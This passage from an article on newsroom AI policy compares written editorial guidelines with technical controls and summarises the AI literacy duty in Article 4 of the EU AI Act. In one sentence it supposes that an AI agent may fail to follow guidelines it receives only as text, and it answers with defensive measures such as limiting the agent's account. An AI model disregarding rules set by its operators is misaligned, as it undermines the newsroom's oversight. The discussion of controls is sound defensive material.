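Brian Alvey of WordPress VIP thinks written policies are not enough. In *Content Guidelines for people and agents in CMSes*, he writes that a policy people can ignore is only a suggestion. The teams he has seen struggle keep their rules in a document that nobody opens again. WordPress VIP sells a CMS to large publishers, so it gains if they want rules built into software, but the phishing trials support a similar conclusion. Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical protection, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site.

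Alvey welcomes an experimental WordPress feature that stores editorial guidelines in the CMS for both people and agents. But an agent can fail to follow a guideline it receives only as text, much as a person can, so the newsroom still needs to limit what the agent's account can do.

People have to choose, maintain and sometimes suspend technical controls, which is the best reply to Alvey. Somebody has to add the CMS to the agent's blocklist, label the comment box and decide whether an exception is safe. If staff don't understand why the research browser can't open the CMS, they may treat the block as a fault and ask for its removal, or move the work to a home laptop. Software also can't stop a reporter from reading a source's name aloud to an assistant on their own phone.

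This is a good argument for training, but not for relying on rules where a software setting would work. A newsroom can enforce the ban on agents in logged-in browsers by providing a locked-down browser for editing, and can set exceptions to expire automatically. The written rule then has to cover what software can't control, especially personal devices, conversations with sources and what to do after a mistake.

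### The AI literacy duty in European law

Newsrooms in the EU also have a legal duty to help staff understand AI under Article 4 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission, the article's original version required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. An amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

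The final law kept a weaker duty on AI literacy. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering people's experience and how they will use the system, but no longer have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty applies to organisations of any size and covers contractors, so a newsroom's measures should include freelancers who use its AI tools on its behalf.

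The Bundesnetzagentur says the law doesn't require a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer. National authorities enforce the duty. The regulator warns that poor AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. It recommends recording what each measure covered, how long it lasted and who took part. Attendance records for the role exercises and the drill would supply most of this, and they can be kept separate from the review notes, which leave out names.
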